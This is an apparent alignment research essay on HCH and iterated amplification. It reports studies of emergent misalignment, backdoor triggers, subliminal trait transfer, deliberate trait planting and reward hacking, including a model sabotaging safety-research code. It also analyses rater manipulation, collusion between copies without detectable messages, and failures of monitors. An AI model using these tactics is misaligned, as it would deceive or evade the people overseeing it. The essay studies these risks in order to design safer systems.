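Suppose an H who is content with the task adds a remark about wider consequences to 1.0% of her answers, and an H who wants to discuss the water supply adds one to 1.1%. A supervisor who reads 200 answers would expect to see about two remarks either way. But if 1,100 of the 100,000 answers contain such a remark, that count is about 130 times as likely to come from the H who wants to discuss the water supply as from the contented one. The designers would call both records fully compliant, but training can still pick up the difference.

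A model could still copy the slightly higher rate of remarks without inferring anything about the person behind it. Researchers can test whether models also make such inferences.

### What models absorb from narrow data

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant helping with code that had security holes, without mentioning them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, about 6% of the trained model's answers were misaligned.

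A control experiment is more relevant to H. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. A model trained on this version showed almost no misalignment outside coding, so the bad code alone can't explain the original result. What the exchanges implied about the assistant also mattered. This is some evidence that models generalise from a narrow record to the sort of character who would have produced it.

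In another version, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular marker. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it wasn't. Anyone who tested it without the marker would have found nothing wrong, and a model of an H who makes exceptions would look roughly the same from outside. But the training data included examples both with and without the marker, whereas a record of H's compliance contains no exceptions.

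Later work supports the idea that a kind of character is involved. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of such models at OpenAI and found patterns linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening those patterns made the models behave worse. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour, so this kind of damage seems easy to repair once somebody notices it.

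*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when an Anthropic model learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

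Designers could therefore encourage H to write down her disagreement, as in "I think you should be looking at the water supply, but you asked about tunnels, and here is the figure." The record would then come from someone who objects openly and does the job anyway, a much better character to copy than someone waiting for a chance to act on her disagreement. But the record would also contain a lot of H's opinions about water, and nobody seems to have tested which effect would be larger.

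All of this concerns work that was visibly bad, either because the code had vulnerabilities or because the programming model was cheating. A reluctant H, however, hands in good work. The closest experiment to her case is *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), in which a model with an odd or harmful disposition produces data that looks innocent.

In the simplest version, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same underlying model, on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

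They repeated this with a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. A similar effect occurred when the teacher wrote out solutions to school maths problems and the researchers kept only correct solutions that looked harmless. The teacher had done its assigned task in those solutions, and checking every one didn't stop its disposition from spreading to the student.

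But the effect mostly depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano, for example, affected other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. The one clear exception was a pair of OpenAI models that apparently shared a starting point. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher and student begin with the same internal settings, a small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the data is about.

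H is a person and shares no internal settings with any model, so the theorem doesn't apply when a model learns from her. Her answers might reveal her motives through small differences in content, such as the remarks about wider consequences, but that would be ordinary inference.

It could apply at the next step, though. In Christiano's training loop, the main model, X, learns mostly from H′, the model that stands in for H. If designers build H′ and X from the same base model, which would be convenient, X might take on dispositions that H′ never showed in its answers. H′ might have got them from H or from somewhere else. Designers might not notice these dispositions even if they checked every answer from H′.

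Building H′ and X from different base models would probably reduce this risk. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that the transfer depends on a few points in the data where teachers with different dispositions would have written different things. It also found that paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to stop the transfer.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring. It adapts the method to deliberately plant traits in ordinary training data. The attack worked on several models, including GPT-4.1, and having a different model paraphrase every sample didn't stop it, so the signal presumably doesn't depend only on quirks of the teacher's internal settings. But this attack was designed to succeed, and nobody would be designing H's records to corrupt the model.

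The claim that a reluctant H is unsafe to learn from therefore has some support, mostly indirect. Models do sometimes generalise from narrow data to a whole character, and training on one model's good work can pass its bad disposition to a closely related model. But no experiment here compared a model trained on compliant answers from people who privately wanted to do something else with one trained on answers from people who were happy with the task. Such an experiment wouldn't be very hard to run, since researchers could pay half the writers to care about something else and forbid them to mention it.

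### Searching for answers that move H

So far, the model has been meant to write what H would write. In max-HCHᴬ, it is meant to write what H would rate highly. These can be very different, because H might give her highest score to an answer she would never have thought of.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 would get top marks from H for a bad reason, such as making her feel that the rules don't apply. An imitator of H writes such an answer about as often as she does. If A instead tries many answers and keeps the one she likes best, its chance of finding at least one of them is about 1% with 100 attempts, 63% with 10,000, and over 99.99% with 100,000, even though H's weakness stays the same. Reinforcement learning also tends to find whatever scores well, although it doesn't work through a list of answers like this.

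*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an AI that learns values by asking people about them could manipulate their answers. If it had a good model of those people, it could choose whom to question, wait until they were tired, and ask leading questions. For example, most people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person than to pushing someone in front of it, even though the two cases are formally similar. An AI that would benefit from a particular answer could ask about the case that produces it.

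H might answer all those questions sincerely. She wouldn't have decided to leave the task, and she would be surprised to hear that she had. So score maximisation can have the same effect as leaving the task, even if nobody chose to leave it.

Having H mark answers instead of writing them also makes her deliberate departures from the task more common. Suppose she would give a top mark to a warning about the water supply in place of a cost estimate. When she writes the answers herself, this matters only when she thinks of the warning. When she marks A's answers, one high score trains A to write more warnings, and A will use whichever warning scores best, whether or not the water is actually bad, unless H can tell. A debate judge faces a similar temptation, but the opposing debater can point out a false alarm.

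If H marks strictly, though, max-HCHᴬ could be the safer design. An imitator copies her wish to change the subject if the record reveals it. A learns only from her marks, so if she gives zero to any answer that ignores the question, A gains nothing by writing one. She might well be able to mark this strictly even if she couldn't resist writing about water herself. Plenty of teachers mark down essays that don't answer the question, even when they share the opinions in them.

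Developers usually train a model to imitate good answers and then train it further on scores, so a finished system could have the problems of both methods.

| Case | Departures it keeps | Departures it loses | Departures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal HCH, made of exact copies of H | Everything H would do for moral reasons, including writing "42" | Those caused by bribes, bad days and office habits | Those that pay, colleagues or fear of dismissal used to prevent, once H knows she is a copy |
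| A simulated person asked what is good (Christiano's 2012 proposal and QACI) | Very few, since she may answer with whatever she thinks best | Changing the subject to something more valuable | Endless delay, spite, and favouring simulated people over real ones |
| HCHᴾ, which imitates H | Those that appear in H's record or that P infers from it | Rare ones that the record gives no hint of | Those from a wrong guess about H's motives, and possibly those from traits that pass unseen between related models |
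| max-HCHᴬ, which maximises H's score | Those H would reward when she sees them | Those H would write herself but wouldn't reward | Answers that win marks by misleading H, including false reasons to break the rules |

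## What happens when one person among thousands departs?

Whichever version of H the designers use, the tree contains many copies, and most of them never write anything the council reads. If one copy departs from its assigned task, the departure may never affect what the council reads, or it may change what everyone else works on.

### How a departure travels

In the transit example, suppose fair estimates for building the two designs are £3.0 billion and £3.1 billion, but the Node working on the first reports £3.3 billion to put the city off tunnels. Her parent, who sees only the number and has no reason to doubt it, tells the top Node that the first design costs more both to build and to maintain.

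The top Node next asks whether the city could manage without tunnels. If the figure had been honest, she might have asked how to reduce the disruption to the city centre. Dozens of Nodes work conscientiously on her question. None of them has departed, and a reviewer who read all their work would find nothing wrong with it.

A Node whose message is too short to persuade her parent can still prompt a follow-up question and continue the argument in her next reply. Converting someone this way would be hard, but it isn't obviously impossible. A Node near the top has an easier time because she chooses the questions for everyone below her and doesn't have to persuade them of anything.

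### Counting departures

Suppose each Node sends out ten subquestions and there are three levels below the top. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 Nodes. If each departs independently with probability 0.001, the chance that nobody departs is 0.999^1,111, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one departure is about 67%. To get the chance of a departure below 1%, the designers would need an H who departs less than once in about 110,000 questions.

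But nine in ten of those Nodes are at the bottom, and a departure there affects the final answer only if the distortion gets past three parents. Let q be the probability that a distorted reply distorts the answer of the parent who receives it. She might instead notice the problem, or the reply might make no difference to her answer.

The table also covers a much larger tree. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, someone asked Christiano what could be done with ten levels, ten questions per Node and a day's thinking each, which comes to about 1.1 billion Nodes. He guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, though he said it was hard to know. (The questioner pointed out that a day isn't even long enough to become fluent in calculus.)

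| Chance that a parent passes a distortion on (q) | Chance the top answer is distorted, 1,111 Nodes | Chance the top answer is distorted, 1.1 billion Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 67% | Virtually 100% |

Each level has ten times as many Nodes as the one above it. If parents stop more than nine in ten distortions, each extra level adds less risk than the last, and a deep tree is about as safe as a shallow one. If they stop fewer, each extra level adds more risk than the last.

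The value of q depends on the kind of distortion. A misplaced decimal point looks wrong, so a parent will often catch it. But the parent is another copy of H, so a reason for leaving the task that convinced H lower down will probably convince her higher up too, provided it fits in the message. Departures that H would defend are therefore likely to travel much further than simple mistakes.

### Copies depart together

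The calculation assumed that each Node decides whether to depart independently of the others. But identical copies given identical input all do the same thing. If all 1,111 Nodes faced exactly the same temptation, the chance of any departure would fall from 67% to 0.1%, but if one Node departed, all the others would depart at the same time. The average number of departures is 1.1 either way.

Real trees would fall somewhere in between, because the Nodes get different questions but some questions would recur. Another commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* noted that Nodes in different branches might prove the same lemma, a small result needed for a bigger proof, thousands of times. If something in that question makes H depart from the task, she departs thousands of times, and the top Node may be treating those branches as independent confirmation.

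The usual protection against rare faults is to do a computation three times and take the majority result. If each run independently fails one time in 1,000, at least two fail about three times in a million. Christiano has proposed a similar scheme for amplification in which three agents discuss a decision, each propose an action, and then vote. If the agents are identical copies of H, they fail together, so the failure rate stays at one in 1,000.

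Copies can also predict one another. An employee who wants a colleague's help to sabotage a project has to sound the colleague out, and the colleague might report her. A Node who would exaggerate the construction costs only if the Node on maintenance did the same doesn't have to ask, because she knows that a copy of herself is thinking the same thing. They send no messages that anyone could intercept, and their figures agree, whereas a mismatch might have exposed them.

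The same ability gives her a reason to stay on the task. A Node who knows that her choice is in effect the choice of every copy in a similar position can't tell herself that one small exception will do no harm. In the toy model, both V and c go up, which probably discourages casual departures but makes serious ones more effective.

One critic of HCH imagined a tree of copies of himself and expected them to politely refuse as soon as they saw the arrangement, sending back something like "lol nope". That departure would be perfectly coordinated and about the least dangerous kind, since the designers would notice it immediately.

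Trained models may be worse than people at recognising their own copies. According to *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, when someone connects two instances of Anthropic's Claude without explaining the situation, versions such as Sonnet and Haiku often struggle to accept that they are talking to another Claude, and even Opus 4.5 sometimes fails to realise it. Later models may do better, and a Node in HCH would normally know who was answering her. But two copies can fall for the same argument without knowing that they are copies.

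### Questions that change what H wants

In the departures described so far, H's values have stayed the same. Udell's 2022 paper on HCH is about what happens if they change. He calls a question adversarial if it leads a Node to reconsider her goals so thoroughly that she stops answering in good faith. She may then use her replies to steer the Nodes above her, as the Node with the £3.3 billion estimate did.

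The name comes from adversarial examples in machine learning, which are inputs that mislead a model because they differ from those it trained on. Suppose a model trained to find bone tumours in X-rays from one hospital has instead learned to look for a slight tint in that hospital's images. Anyone who knows this can change a diagnosis by changing the tint. Udell worries that people have only faced questions that other people come up with, whereas HCH would explore far more questions, and H's good sense may fail on the unfamiliar ones.

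Udell considers three sorts of adversarial question. The first is the ideological argument, which has made people drop their goals and fight for new ones. He thinks a carefully chosen H, forewarned and in a research frame of mind, should mostly resist such arguments.

Threats worry him more. Suppose a Node uses an automated theorem prover to check her model of the world, and it returns a proof that unless she acts in a certain way, somebody will simulate many copies of her and torture them. She goes through it line by line and can't find a mistake. Nobody has yet come across a convincing threat of this kind, but Udell thinks one would move even a level-headed person. (Her values needn't change at all here. The threat works because of them.)

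The third sort is text that no human would think of writing, perhaps even apparent nonsense that alters a reader's goals the way flashing lights can cause a seizure. Udell argues that some such text probably exists, because brains didn't evolve to be secure and the number of possible short texts is enormous. That may be true, but it is little indication of how often HCH would encounter such text. The risk grows if a Node has a program search all possible texts or programs for one that gets a particular result, so his rulebook forbids such searches.

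Besides rulebooks and short messages, Udell describes thought policing, a remedy he takes from Christiano. A second set of Nodes reads the working notes of the first and removes any Node who seems to have abandoned the assigned task. This roughly doubles the resources needed. Saunders also suggested holding a debate about whether a question is too manipulative for a Node to read. Udell accepts that faster, less careful systems would have an advantage over an HCH with all these safeguards.

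These checks still depend on H, or on somebody like her. A checker who reads the argument that persuaded her copy to depart from the task may be persuaded too, and a debate judge can be swayed by something other than the merits. Using a different person as the checker should help, and so should showing the checker only part of the notes.

Wei Dai asked about hostile AI systems outside HCH that could search for an innocent-looking message that leads to an adversarial question once HCH starts working on it. Udell replied that he had been picturing a world where AI-assisted adversaries didn't yet have access to HCH. That assumption might be reasonable for a research tool in a locked building, but not for one that takes questions from the public.

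Even perfect screening would only keep H as she was when the designers chose her, and she was already willing then to write "42" or ruin the deportation timetable.

### Attractors

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, considers how more ordinary behaviour could cause problems. He borrows the idea of an attractor from the mathematics of systems that change over time. In HCH, an attractor is a relatively small set of messages where a person who receives one message from the set tends to send out another from the same set. For example, if very sad text makes H write more very sad text, the sadness can spread through the tree. Careful reasoning might spread in the same way.

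An attractor has to repair itself. Text that works like flashing lights is a poor candidate because changing a few characters would probably stop it working. A good joke survives bad retellings because other people go on to tell it properly. Steiner therefore expects the strongest attractors to look like exaggerated forms of ordinary human nature. His suggestions include ways of framing a problem, emotional styles, seductive conspiracy theories, and convincing arguments that everybody should be doing something else.

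The water supply case is an example of that last kind. A Node near the bottom writes that whoever asked about transit urgently needs to know about the water. Her parent also cares about people getting ill, so she passes the message on, perhaps with better wording. No adversary is involved and nobody's values have changed.

Adversarial examples are very hard to remove, but they may never come up unless somebody searches for them. People's habits lead to attractors without any search, though changing the set-up is more likely to remove them. Udell found this persuasive and agreed that adversarial questions would matter less as long as HCH didn't create adversaries of its own.

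Steiner's definition fits questions passed down the tree better than answers passed up. A parent's answer also depends on her own question and the other replies, so no small set of messages is certain to reproduce itself. For answers, he uses a looser idea, the probable attractor, which has a high chance of surviving each step. In the ten-level tree, a framing that survives each step with probability 0.9 reaches the top from the bottom 39% of the time, compared with 91% if the probability is 0.99.

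His main concern is that this makes the answers worse, even if nobody means any harm. If H starts with an unhelpful way of looking at a philosophical problem, so does every copy. She could ask the tree for arguments that might change her mind, but she would tend to get the ones most persuasive to someone like her, which may not be the sound ones.

One reply is that human researchers have the same weakness, so if HCH would get stuck, we probably would too. Steiner partly agreed, but he calls HCH a psychological monoculture, and the messages between copies hold far less than a person remembers from one day to the next. An ordinary research community also usually includes a few people who think the fashionable approach is silly.

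### More than one consistent answer

Some solutions to HCH's circular definition are very strange. Suppose that when H is asked "Which design is better?", she asks HCH the same question and copies the reply. The answers "the first", "the second" and "banana" are then all consistent with the definition. Each is a fixed point, meaning that if HCH gives that answer, H gives it too.

A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* raised a worse possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes H into giving that same answer to every question. An HCH that always gave it would fit the definition. Christiano agreed that the definition doesn't always pick out a single system. He thought designers would have to rule out bad solutions themselves rather than count on a method to find the right one automatically.

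In Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, for example, Harry tries to use time travel to find the two prime factors of 181,429. He plans what to write and send back after reading a note from his future self, so that the only note he could consistently receive is one with the right factors. The note that arrives says "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in shaky handwriting. Harry's own hand shakes as he copies it out and sends it back. He had worked out which numbers were consistent with his plan but had forgotten that a frightening enough message would make him abandon it.

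Designers can avoid having several solutions by making sure every chain of questions ends. If H always sends out smaller questions than the one she received, and answers the smallest ones alone, then the answers at the bottom don't depend on HCH. They determine the answers one level up, and so on to the top. H could also pass down a list of the questions above her, so that nobody asks one of them again. A universal answer can then appear only if somebody in the tree comes up with it, but it could still do harm, because a Node who came across it could send it upwards.

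Training could bring the problem back. A model that predicts what H will say after reading the model's own answers can become more accurate by making H more predictable. If it shows her a message she is very likely to pass on and predicts that she will, it is usually right. Training one level at a time, as described earlier for HCHᴾ, should help, since each level learns from answers the previous level has already settled. Steiner thinks that removing the incentive entirely might require expensive training data, much of it from actual people.

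### Do the departures add up to anything?

Most of H's errors probably aren't coordinated towards a goal. Suppose a total is the sum of 100 equally large estimates, each typically off by 10% in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 1%. Even errors that don't cancel aren't a plan, because they don't adapt when someone blocks them. Somebody trying to redirect the council would try another approach if a sceptical parent blocked the first.

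Christiano is optimistic partly because he sees no optimisation pressure towards misalignment. By Udell's account, he also expects deliberate safeguards to scale better with extra computing power than accidental hazards do, so the safeguards should become stronger relative to the hazards as the tree grows.

This is fairly convincing for inability and slackness, but less so for departures, because the copies share the same values. If 100 Nodes would all like the city to give up on tunnels and each adds 10% to her estimate, the total is 10% too high, even if they never discuss it. An H who departs after careful thought also already has a goal, and can use the Nodes below her to pursue it. The remaining reassurance is that most questions give H no reason to depart, and that different branches will often tempt her in different directions.

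There can also be a bad result that nobody was aiming for, because parents have to choose which replies to pass on. Suppose 1,000 Nodes at the bottom of the ten-level tree each add an urgent message for whoever is at the top:

- 10 messages are true and important, and each parent passes them on half the time.
- 10 are false but gripping, and each parent passes them on 90% of the time.
- 980 are false and dull, and each parent passes them on 10% of the time.

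Everybody passed on what seemed to matter most, and nobody lied. Yet after nine parents, we should expect about four of the gripping falsehoods to get through, and the chance that even one of the true messages does is about 2%.

The result depends on the invented pass rates. If H recognised important truths as readily as she was gripped by falsehoods, the two would arrive equally often. But people in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments mostly couldn't tell which claims were inaccurate, so the invented rates aren't far-fetched. Matters could be worse in practice, because people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers without really meaning to, and an answer without caveats is more likely to get passed on.

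Dai doubted that human organisations tell us much about this, because economists mostly attribute their inefficiency to members wanting different things, and copies of H want the same thing. The critic who pictured his own copies mutinying replied that in the startups of about 20 people he had experienced, hardly anybody seemed to be scheming for credit, but they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. This is one person's impression, and startup employees do have some interests of their own, but it suggests that good intentions aren't enough to make a group coordinate well.

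He was more hopeful about versions of HCH in which the Nodes can run experiments. A Node who can test the city's water can reject a false alarm, however gripping. He also thought that copies of himself would watch for catchy messages, but he suspected that most people would say the same about their own copies and that most of them would be wrong.

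## Would a supervised team or an obedient assistant solve it?

In a tree made of copies of H, only other copies of H can check H's judgement. A real project could hire several people with different opinions and give them a manager. Or it could replace everyone in the tree with an AI assistant that has no views about how the city should spend its money.

### Christiano's case that the problem is small

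In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Christiano (2021) argued for the supervised team. He had recently left OpenAI, where he managed the alignment team. When a participant asked about the motives of the people in HCH and amplification, he said he mostly didn't think this was a major issue. He wasn't sure exactly where he and the participant disagreed, so he offered several possibilities.

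One was that the questioner pictured H as cut off from the world. Christiano had in mind something like the work outside contractors already do for AI companies, producing the data that models learn from. These contractors discuss the work with the model's designers, including what values the labels might reflect and what to do when contractors disagree. Suppose a contractor is asked about construction costs and writes about the water supply instead. A reviewer notices and asks why. The contractor explains, and the reviewer promises to tell the council about the water separately. After that conversation, which no copy of H can have, the contractor sends in figures.

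Christiano also said that none of his proposals depended on H's behaviour carrying over to unfamiliar situations, because the project would collect people's answers to the kinds of questions that matter. If a model offered H bribes or threatened her, real employees would be reading the messages, which he said would make the job stressful. The team could flag any model that kept sending such messages, make sure training didn't reward this behaviour, and coach the people who received them.

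He also didn't think that H makes many value judgements. She doesn't have to be especially creative or wise, because her job is to help build a process that responds sensibly to evidence, and most of the decisions come from that process. For example, the transit question might depend on whether a quiet street is worth more than a cheap tunnel. H could say which she prefers, or she could send out questions about what residents have said and how much weight the council gave to noise in past decisions, then report which option the answers support. The second approach gives her fewer chances to put her own opinions into the result.

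Christiano wasn't sure what opportunity costs the questioner meant. Unmonitored contractors will sometimes do sloppy work, and somebody on a machine-learning team might slack off on inputs they don't care about, but he didn't think either case was much like the scenario under discussion.

He also thought most of H's errors wouldn't contribute to the large-scale pursuit of a goal within HCH. He accepted that contractors' behavior can differ systematically from what designers want, and that this can easily be worse than random noise. But a team can monitor such differences, and giving a biased answer is very different from working against users.

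He took seriously the danger that a model trained hard enough could produce text that makes H behave malignly. He thought any human would struggle to handle such text, whatever their motives, and that it would probably be causing chaos in the outside world too.

### The questioner's rejoinder

The questioner conceded having thought too much about an isolated human and too little about a human process, but still saw a significant issue.

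By doing the assigned task, H would give up chances to do good, such as telling the council about its water supply instead of its transit designs. So the questioner worried less that a model would extort H than that it would persuade her. This weakens Christiano's picture of stressed employees raising the alarm. People report threats, but someone who has read a good argument for helping the sick may not think there is anything to report.

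The questioner also argued that when H can reply in free text, every decision she makes is implicitly a value judgement. Suppose H knows ten relevant facts about the cost of a tunnel and has room for three. Even if she never says what she prefers, she has to pick one of 120 possible sets. All of them are accurate, but some will make the tunnel look much better than others.

That seems right, but Christiano only needs the value judgements to be small and visible enough for a team to manage. A team can agree on which facts belong in a cost estimate, but it can't agree on every question. H will fill the gaps with her own sense of what matters, so the size of the problem depends on how much her judgements could change the answer.

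The rejoinder also covered the reluctant H described earlier, who complies only to stay on the project. The main worry was that the pattern of bias in her answers might reveal what sort of process had produced them, and that a model might learn this too.

Supervision could make that worse. The contractor who stopped writing about water may have stopped because the reviewer convinced her, or because she noticed that colleagues who wrote about it lost their contracts. Either way, the reviewer sees a run of good figures. Managers who want to convince people rather than silence them should make it safe to object, for example by renewing the contracts of people who complain but still do the work.

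The questioner was tentative about all of this, and thought it very possible that nothing of substance would be left after closer scrutiny.

### What changes when the stakes rise

Much of Christiano's case is convincing under ordinary conditions. A team can catch slack work and talk to a member who is fixated on water. Its members also have different opinions, so they don't all fail together as copies do.

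But a team is only as reluctant to depart from the task as its members are. Suppose five people vote independently on whether to give the assigned answer.

| Chance that one member would depart | Chance that most of the five would |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% |

When the temptation would move only the odd enthusiast, the vote makes departures much rarer. When it would move most decent people, the vote makes them more common. On a question about tunnels, the team is probably near the top of the table. If the team learns that "42" will save the world, it is at the bottom. (People who work together also persuade each other, so independence is a generous assumption.)

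Monitoring has the same limit, because a supervisor looks for answers that differ from what the team wants, and in the deportation case the whole team might want to ruin the timetable. They would discuss it, agree, and record it as good practice. This may still be better than relying on one person's conscience, because several people would have to hear the argument and somebody outside could later ask them about it. But the officials still wouldn't have a system that sticks to their task.

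Collecting answers to the questions that matter works if the team can find those questions in advance. But the questioner pointed out that a question can reveal who is asking and why. The training data might include thousands of questions about timetables but none from a government planning deportations.

The question mentioned earlier, whose answer would be the last piece of information needed to build a far more powerful AI, is a harder case. A commenter on Udell's 2022 paper raised it in reply to people who say amplification will be useful enough before H's motives start to matter. The question could come up just as the project reaches its target, and the stakes would be enormous whether the change took two minutes or two years.

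The objection is fair, since a project that hopes to transform AI research can't assume its questions will stay routine. But the team would see an unusual question coming. They could break it into stages, bring in outsiders, and let H object before she answered, none of which a lone Node could do.

The commenter also sensibly advised imagining H as a single person when looking for problems, so that nobody dismisses them too quickly, and as a process involving a whole team when looking for solutions. Udell agreed that a research group with bylaws and good tools might resist dangerous ideas better than one person.

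### Building the tree from an assistant

If people's own aims cause the trouble, the designers could amplify something that has no aims of its own. In place of H, each Node would be a corrigible assistant, which accepts correction from its overseers.

Christiano's version of this assistant is "act-based". It chooses actions based on what its user would want it to do next, if the user had a long time to think about it, and not based on the user's long-term goals. The chess program AlphaZero, which aims to win, gives a rough illustration. Its network immediately suggests a move, and a long search may then find a better one. An act-based assistant would try to play the move that the search would settle on, without forming its own plan to win.

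Christiano thinks this makes the assistant robust to some kinds of error. The assistant needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that the user wouldn't approve of being killed. But an AI that pursues a slightly wrong description of the user's long-term goals might kill a user who got in the way.

The standard also usefully separates the departures from the task that a good assistant would make from those it wouldn't. On reflection, whoever asked for the capital of France would rather read "42" and live, so the assistant would write "42". The council would probably be glad of a line about its water, so the assistant would add one. It wouldn't exaggerate the cost of tunnels, because the council wouldn't want that however long it thought. But it would give the officials a timetable that works, unless long reflection would change their minds about the deportations.

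The assistant has to apply this standard at every level of the tree. Suppose the council wants a metro line open in five years, and a Node plans backwards from that goal. The line needs approval this year, so the council has to vote soon, and the vote will go smoothly if the residents' objections arrive after it. Christiano says that if a Node's planning leads it to prevent some meddlesome human from stopping the plan, the Node should notice that this step is bad. That Node has to notice, because the top Node may see only "hold the vote in March".

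Christiano expected this to need a larger tree for the same performance, since every Node has more to consider. He hoped the overhead would be small for the trained model. When asked whether a system could keep the wish to be corrigible throughout its planning, he said it looked doable to him but he wasn't sure.

Even if every Node is good, the tree as a whole may not be. As Christiano put it, "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." He hoped to show that if one version of the system is aligned, the next will be too, but said the argument isn't trivial. With invented numbers, if each of 20 rounds of training has a 99% chance of preserving corrigibility, the chance of preserving it through all 20 is about 82%. Christiano has also argued that corrigibility tends to repair itself, because an assistant that mostly accepts correction will help people find the places where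 it doesn't. If so, the chance could be a lot higher, provided the assistant is corrigible enough to begin with.

Wei Dai, who had doubts about learning corrigibility from short messages, also worried that an amplified assistant might understand people less well than other people do. People understand each other partly through assumptions about human values that they inherited or picked up over a lifetime, and they revise those assumptions by a process in the brain that nobody understands. An amplified assistant would have to improvise a substitute, which might be much worse in the short run. In the long run, the assistant would also have to get better at understanding people, and might do that less well than people do. Dai thought these risks were separate, so an assistant that does well at first could still go wrong later.

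Christiano replied that this way of counting would give thousands of separate risks, one for every important human ability that might fail to carry over. He didn't expect amplification to solve all of them. The assistant could admit ignorance or hand the problem to some other process. He was aiming for an AI that could discuss the risk coherently with people and act reasonably given its limited abilities.

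That is a much lower standard, and probably the right one for our purposes. An assistant that misreads the council but says it isn't sure leaves the council in charge. Dai's objection still applies, though, if the assistant doesn't know it has misread the council.

### Why trust an assistant that doesn't copy H?

Udell also liked the idea of an obedient system. He had assumed that iterated amplification was meant to build a first AI research assistant, which would help people design something better. He thought a "meek" hierarchy that works on whatever people ask was fine for this, even if they ask plainly inferior questions. He accepted that meek systems can fail in ways that a wise, independent system wouldn't, since people have to think very carefully about what to ask them to work on.

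The commenter didn't object to a meek system but had seen no argument that amplification would produce one. The usual claim is that the system is aligned because it imitates H. As in the France example, anyone who wants it to do something H wouldn't do needs a reason to trust it other than H's character. For those exceptions, the commenter didn't know how to finish the sentence "but it's still aligned because..."

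These cases may be rare. If H and the meek version agree on 999,999 questions in a million, H's good character is a reason to trust the system on those. But the remaining question could be the most important one, and on that question the designers have chosen to override the person whose judgement they were relying on.

They could hire somebody who really does obey. The system could then imitate her every time, but her character would reassure people much less. Designers trusted the original H partly because she would refuse to do terrible things, and an obedient H is only as safe as the people who give her orders. That might be acceptable for Udell's research assistant, if it had a few careful users and a short life. It would be a bad basis for a product that anyone can use. (A judge who follows the rules whatever happens is uncomfortable for much the same reason.)

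A more promising answer is that H could sincerely play the part of an assistant. The designers ask her to write what an ideal corrigible assistant would write, and the system imitates her in that role, so nobody has to make exceptions. People often play roles like this. For example, a barrister may argue for a client she privately thinks is guilty, and people who know the job don't consider her dishonest.

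However, a person who takes on a role can also drop it. A barrister who learned that her client was about to blow up the courthouse would stop arguing his case and warn people. If H plays the assistant only because she agreed to, we are again relying on a promise, which she could break if doing so would do enough good.

But H might have a better reason for staying in the role. She may think that nobody can yet tell whether a powerful AI system has good values, and that people should therefore be able to correct such systems even when the systems disagree. She can apply this view to a system built from herself. She would then want to stay in the role for the sake of the world, and her reason would get stronger as the tree gets more powerful, because a more powerful system can do more damage if people lose control of it.

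In the toy model, H departs once p exceeds (1 + c) / V. The trouble was that V could grow while c stayed the same. For this H, c grows too. If c is always half of V, she has to be slightly more than 50% sure before she departs, however high the stakes are. If c is at least as large as V, she never departs, because the threshold is above 100%.

She would still write "42", because keeping people in charge does not help them if they are dead. She could also refuse to help with the deportations and say why, so that everybody could see what happened and overrule or replace her. She would only have to give up secret sabotage. Many people would think she was wrong to give it up, and in the case of the timetable they might be right.

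On this account, the system is aligned because it imitates a person who wants it to stay correctable, which partly completes the commenter's sentence. The argument still depends on finding such a person and on the model learning that motive rather than a similar one, and a record of good answers won't show whether either has happened.

Starting from an AI that already behaves like an assistant avoids having to find a person, but then the designers could not argue from H's character. They would need direct evidence about the assistant, such as how it behaves in hard tests and what happens inside it. If they had the powerful inspection tools that Udell thinks amplification needs anyway, it would matter much less whether they started from an assistant or from H.

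### Pride when nobody is watching

H has to keep to her role even when she knows that no supervisor will read her answer. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at the science nonprofit Astera, describes a motive that could make her do this in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). "IDA" stands for iterated distillation and amplification, another name for iterated amplification.

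He doesn't think amplification would work very well, and expects that when somebody eventually builds a superintelligence, systems built that way will matter about as much as internet search engines. Part of his reasoning is in a companion post, *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. People keep learning as they work, and he thinks a model can't acquire this ability by imitating them. If a system did keep learning, the ability would come from code that kept collecting data and retraining the model.

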